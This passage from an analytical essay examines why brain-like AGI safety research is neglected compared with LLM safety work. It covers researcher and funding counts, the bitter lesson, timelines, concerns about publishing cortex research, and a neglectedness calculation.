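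Counting by organisation instead gives about 600 people in technical AI safety in 2025. That count includes only 15 people at OpenAI, whereas Arb estimates that more than 500 people work on the teams at AI companies that train models to behave well. The totals depend heavily on what counts as safety work, but on any definition a handful of people work on brain-like AGI and several hundred work on LLMs. Arb also estimates that the field grows by about 20% a year. At that rate, a field of 600 gains ten people a month, at least twice as many as work on brain-like AGI altogether.

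Byrnes cites a figure of about $150 million a year for all AGI safety work worldwide, and guesses that alignment research unrelated to LLMs gets well under 1% of it, or less than $1.5 million. His guess is probably too low, since ten researchers at $150,000 each would use up that amount, and more than ten people seem to work on the theory agendas alone. Even if the true share is ten times his guess, more than nine-tenths of the money goes to other safety work.

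### Plenty of neuroscience, little of it about rewards

Neuroscience is a large and well-funded field. In October 2026, one private initiative put three times that yearly safety total into autism research alone, according to The Transmitter's *Private initiative invests $450 million in autism research* (2026). A few weeks later, The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) described a plan to model the human brain from data that scientists will collect over five years. Astera (2025) has promised more than $600 million over a decade for research on how the brain produces conscious experience and intelligent behaviour.

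Very little neuroscience research is about where an animal's goals come from. Byrnes thinks neuroscientists have written many thousands of papers on how rewards change what an animal learns, and practically none directly on how the brain calculates those rewards. Researchers usually map circuits in the hypothalamus only when they matter for a common disease. They know a lot about the hunger circuits, for instance, because of obesity. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne complain that recent detailed wiring maps cover pieces of cortex but leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour.

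### Scaling and the bitter lesson

Nobody seems to have surveyed safety researchers about why they avoid studying the brain, so any explanation is partly guesswork. The most obvious cause is that AI made enormous progress without neuroscience. DeepMind borrowed ideas from neuroscience in its early years, and its chief executive gave talks with titles like "A systems neuroscience approach to building AGI". But Asterisk reports that by about 2020 many people in AI had accepted what Rich Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, called the "bitter lesson".

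Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" looked back over 70 years of AI research. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but simpler methods that could use more computing power eventually worked better. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, relied mainly on searching some 200 million positions a second. *Scaling laws* then made the lesson practical by showing that an LLM's errors fall predictably as its makers add data and computing power. A company could now estimate what it would gain from a larger model, which nobody could do for a year of studying the hippocampus.

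This explains why AI companies lost interest in the brain, but it is a weaker reason for safety researchers to do so. Sutton objected to building human knowledge into programs and favoured general learning methods. If the cortex runs such a method, an engineer who copies it is following his advice. Sutton has also argued, in a 2025 chapter with David Silver, that future agents will learn mostly from their own experience. Such agents would be closer to what Byrnes expects than to LLMs. The bitter lesson is also about performance, and although more computing power makes a learner better at getting reward, somebody still has to decide what to reward.

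Marblestone makes a similar point in Asterisk. He divides AI research into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and thinks engineers have largely mastered the first two without much help from neuroscience. He expects researchers to learn more from the brain about training signals. But he accepts that if large enough LLMs turn out to be enough for AGI, Byrnes's model is of little use to AI safety.

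### Time, experiments and jobs

Many people in the field expect AGI soon. Arb lists statements by leaders of the biggest AI companies about when AI will fully automate AI research, with dates including mid-2027, March 2028 and a range from 2028 to 2035. Anyone who believes the earlier dates has little reason to work on brain-mapping projects that may take many years to produce results. Existing systems also need attention. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

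Short timelines are a reason to give brain-like AGI a lower probability, but lowering its priority again because the research is slow would count the same reason twice. The early dates mostly come from people who expect LLMs or their descendants to become AGI. If they are right, work on brain-like AGI will be largely wasted, however quickly anyone does it. If they are wrong, there is probably more time than they think. The exception is if LLMs soon help somebody find the cortex's learning rule, in which case slow research would come too late.

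Someone with an idea for making an LLM more honest can also train a small model and get a result the same day, but Byrnes has no brain-like AGI to test his ideas on. In *My AGI safety research*, he compares his 2025 attempt to apply neuroscience to alignment to wading through waist-deep mud. He finds neuroscience itself much easier, because it has a lot of experimental evidence and its questions certainly have answers, while the alignment problem might not have one.

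Researchers who need publications will notice that Arb's review lists 44 papers and posts on *sparse coding*, a technique for breaking an LLM's internal activity into recognisable features, and 6 on brain-like AGI safety. The review exaggerates this gap somewhat because, as Arb admits, it mostly found work on problems people already know how to write papers about.

AI companies hire people to make their own products behave as intended, and nobody sells a brain-like AGI. Byrnes doubts that profit-seeking companies will ever face immediate economic pressure to do the most important kind of alignment research. People who want to work with him have no obvious way to do so, since he isn't looking to hire or supervise anyone and the subject has no regular meeting place. When Gunnar Zarncke, a reader of his series, formed a small group to simulate instincts and learning in a toy world, he asked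 in the comments how to apply for funding.

Researchers could seek ordinary science grants instead, but Byrnes advises against it. Early on, he looked for projects that would both help with AGI safety and satisfy a conventional funder. He now thinks that blogging in his spare time, around a full-time job and two young children, did far more good than working all day on the best of those projects would have. He also says that people with good ideas have a decent chance of getting money from funders who care about AGI safety. If he is right, the field is short of suitable people as well as money.

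### Two fields and a complicated brain

Suitable people are rare partly because the work requires knowledge of both neuroscience and AI safety. Byrnes's introduction to the subject runs to about 200 pages, much of it neuroscience that a machine-learning researcher would never have needed. Byrnes also thinks a doctorate in neuroscience would teach someone many facts about the hypothalamus, but almost certainly not how to fit them into a theory of reward functions or of how innate circuits respond to learned concepts.

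One person can learn both, however. Byrnes says he knew essentially no neuroscience in 2019. Five years later he published his sketch of human social instincts, which he considers his biggest advance on the subject. Five years is no longer than a doctorate, but it is a long time for someone who expects AGI in 2028.

Many people also assume that the brain is too complicated to be worth the trouble. Byrnes replies that engineers need only the cortex's learning algorithm. That supports his claim that somebody could build a brain-like AGI, but it doesn't help much with making one safe, because the social instincts he wants to copy depend on the hypothalamus and brainstem. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), he says these parts are harder to understand than the cortex, so the objection is strongest against the research that matters most for safety.

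### Could publishing the research do harm?

Some safety researchers may avoid studying the brain because they fear that success would do harm. If somebody published a correct account of how the cortex learns, AI companies could start using it at once, before anyone knew what rewards to give the resulting AI. One commenter who doubted Byrnes's prediction of a sudden jump declined to ask for his full reasoning because sharing it might be dangerous. Nobody knows how common this caution is, since people who keep quiet leave no record. But Byrnes writes that practically everyone in AGI safety thinks many of their colleagues' projects would make things worse if they succeeded.

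Byrnes's answer is to choose which discoveries to speed up. Bostrom called this *differential technological development*, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them. Byrnes would like neuroscientists to work out the hypothalamus and brainstem first, ideally long before the cortex and other learning systems. If they worked out the learning systems first, engineers would have algorithms powerful enough for AGI but wouldn't know how to make them compassionate, even if they wanted to.

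Byrnes applied this test to *connectomics*, the mapping of connections between neurons, and concluded that it should go ahead. He expects better maps to reveal little more about the cortex's learning rule but a great deal about the innate circuits of the hypothalamus. He says he would happily give up 20 papers based on brain scans for one that traces where neurons connect.

This is sensible advice for a researcher choosing a project, but it has several weak points as a plan for the world. Byrnes admits that neuroscience is doing the opposite. He thinks almost all of the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. These researchers are more numerous and have the easier job, so they may well finish first.

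Byrnes's own funder, Astera, is supporting the kind of research he wants to delay. Its co-founder, Jed McCaleb, announced in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* (2026) that Astera had committed more than $1 billion over the coming decade to building AGI with ideas from the brain. George, who built the network that read CAPTCHAs, left DeepMind to run the research. McCaleb says the aim is "safe, efficient and aligned AGI", but Astera also hopes for a "tight iterative loop" between its neuroscience and AI teams, which would make it hard to keep discoveries about the cortex from the people trying to build AGI.

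Researchers also can't restrict a new tool to one part of the brain. A cheaper way to trace neurons in the hypothalamus will work in the cortex too. Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect AI to drive the next advances in mapping the brain's wiring, partly by producing simulations and predictive models of neural circuits. Such models could help people understand innate drives, but they could also help people understand how the cortex learns. The subject matter overlaps too, because explaining how an innate circuit trains a Thought Assessor requires finding out something about how Thought Assessors learn.

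Byrnes sees another benefit in complete maps, which is that they might make whole brain emulation more realistic, and an emulated person would be more predictable than an unfamiliar AGI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that emulation research in general does more harm than good. Citing Byrnes, it allows that connectomics may be an exception if it avoids reverse-engineering the learning algorithm. But Byrnes says that a wiring map isn't enough to emulate a brain. He expects people to understand the learning algorithm well enough to build a brain-like AGI before they can emulate anyone, so a serious attempt at emulation would probably produce that dangerous knowledge first.

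Although the hazard is therefore a good reason to keep quiet about the cortex, it does little to justify ignoring the hypothalamus. A few safety researchers publishing on social instincts add little to the risk from a billion-dollar programme that is already under way.

### How much is neglect worth?

Byrnes gives two reasons for working on brain-like AGI instead of LLMs. The one he calls undiplomatic is that he expects LLMs to level off before they become AGI. The diplomatic one, which holds even if he is wrong about that, is that nobody knows what kind of algorithm the first AGI will use, so safety researchers should prepare for several, and far fewer people are preparing for brain-like AGI than for LLMs.

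A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong this second argument is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the first AGI will be brain-like, with 3 people preparing for it, and a 90% chance that it will descend from LLMs, with 600 people preparing for that. Dividing each probability by the number of people gives:

10% ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3% per person

90% ÷ 600 = 0.15% per person

By this measure, each person working on brain-like AGI covers 22 times as much of the risk. But these are averages, and someone choosing a career needs to know what one more person would add. A common assumption is that progress slows as a field grows, so that each doubling of the workforce brings the same amount of progress. The formula is then roughly:

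value of one more person ≈ p × t ÷ n

Here p is the probability of that kind of AGI, n is the number of people already working on it, and t is the work's *tractability*, meaning how much a doubling of the workforce achieves. On the same assumption, the best way to divide a fixed number of people is in proportion to p × t. The results for 603 people depend heavily on tractability and on whether AI could do the work later:

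| Assumption | Value of one more person on brain-like AGI, compared with one more on LLMs | Best division of 603 people (brain-like, LLM) |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of work are equally tractable | 22 times | 60, 543 |
| Brain-like work is a tenth as tractable | 2.2 times | 7, 596 |
| The same, with an 80% chance that AI will do the brain-like work in time | 0.4 times | 1, 602 |
| The same, with the 80% chance applying to both kinds of work | 2.2 times | 7, 596 |

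If the work is equally tractable, the brain route should have about 60 people, and its neglect is a serious mistake. If it is a tenth as tractable, the right number is about 7, not far above Arb's estimate of 1 to 5. Lowering the probability from 10% to 1% has a similar effect, reducing the advantage of one more person from 22 times to about 2. So a tiny workforce doesn't by itself show that anyone has made a mistake.

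Nobody has measured tractability, but low tractability would fit Byrnes's slow progress in 2025, when he had no system to test and no complete map of the circuits he wanted to copy. The formula may also be wrong for very small fields. Three people might achieve almost nothing until ten more have done the groundwork, or they might quickly find easy results that others have overlooked. Byrnes thought in 2020 that there were many such results, but his two main plans still have problems he can't solve.

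The third row of the table may persuade people who expect AI to take over research soon. But it treats AI as a substitute for human work on only one of the two problems, and probably the wrong one. Automated researchers have done best on LLM failures that benchmarks can measure, and there is no benchmark for a brain-like AGI's reward function. If AI is equally likely to take over both kinds of work, the discount cancels out, as in the last row.

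Waiting for AI is also a gamble that safe motives for a brain-like AGI will be designed before the cortex's learning rule is found. An AI that could design those motives could probably help find the learning rule too, and companies would have more reason to pay for the learning rule. Some of the safety work can't wait. An AI could quickly read every paper on the hypothalamus, but somebody would still have to collect and image the brain tissue, which takes years. The mapping that Marblestone and Payne want to fund is therefore among the brain-route work least likely to become redundant, and it would be useful to whoever designs the reward function, human or AI.
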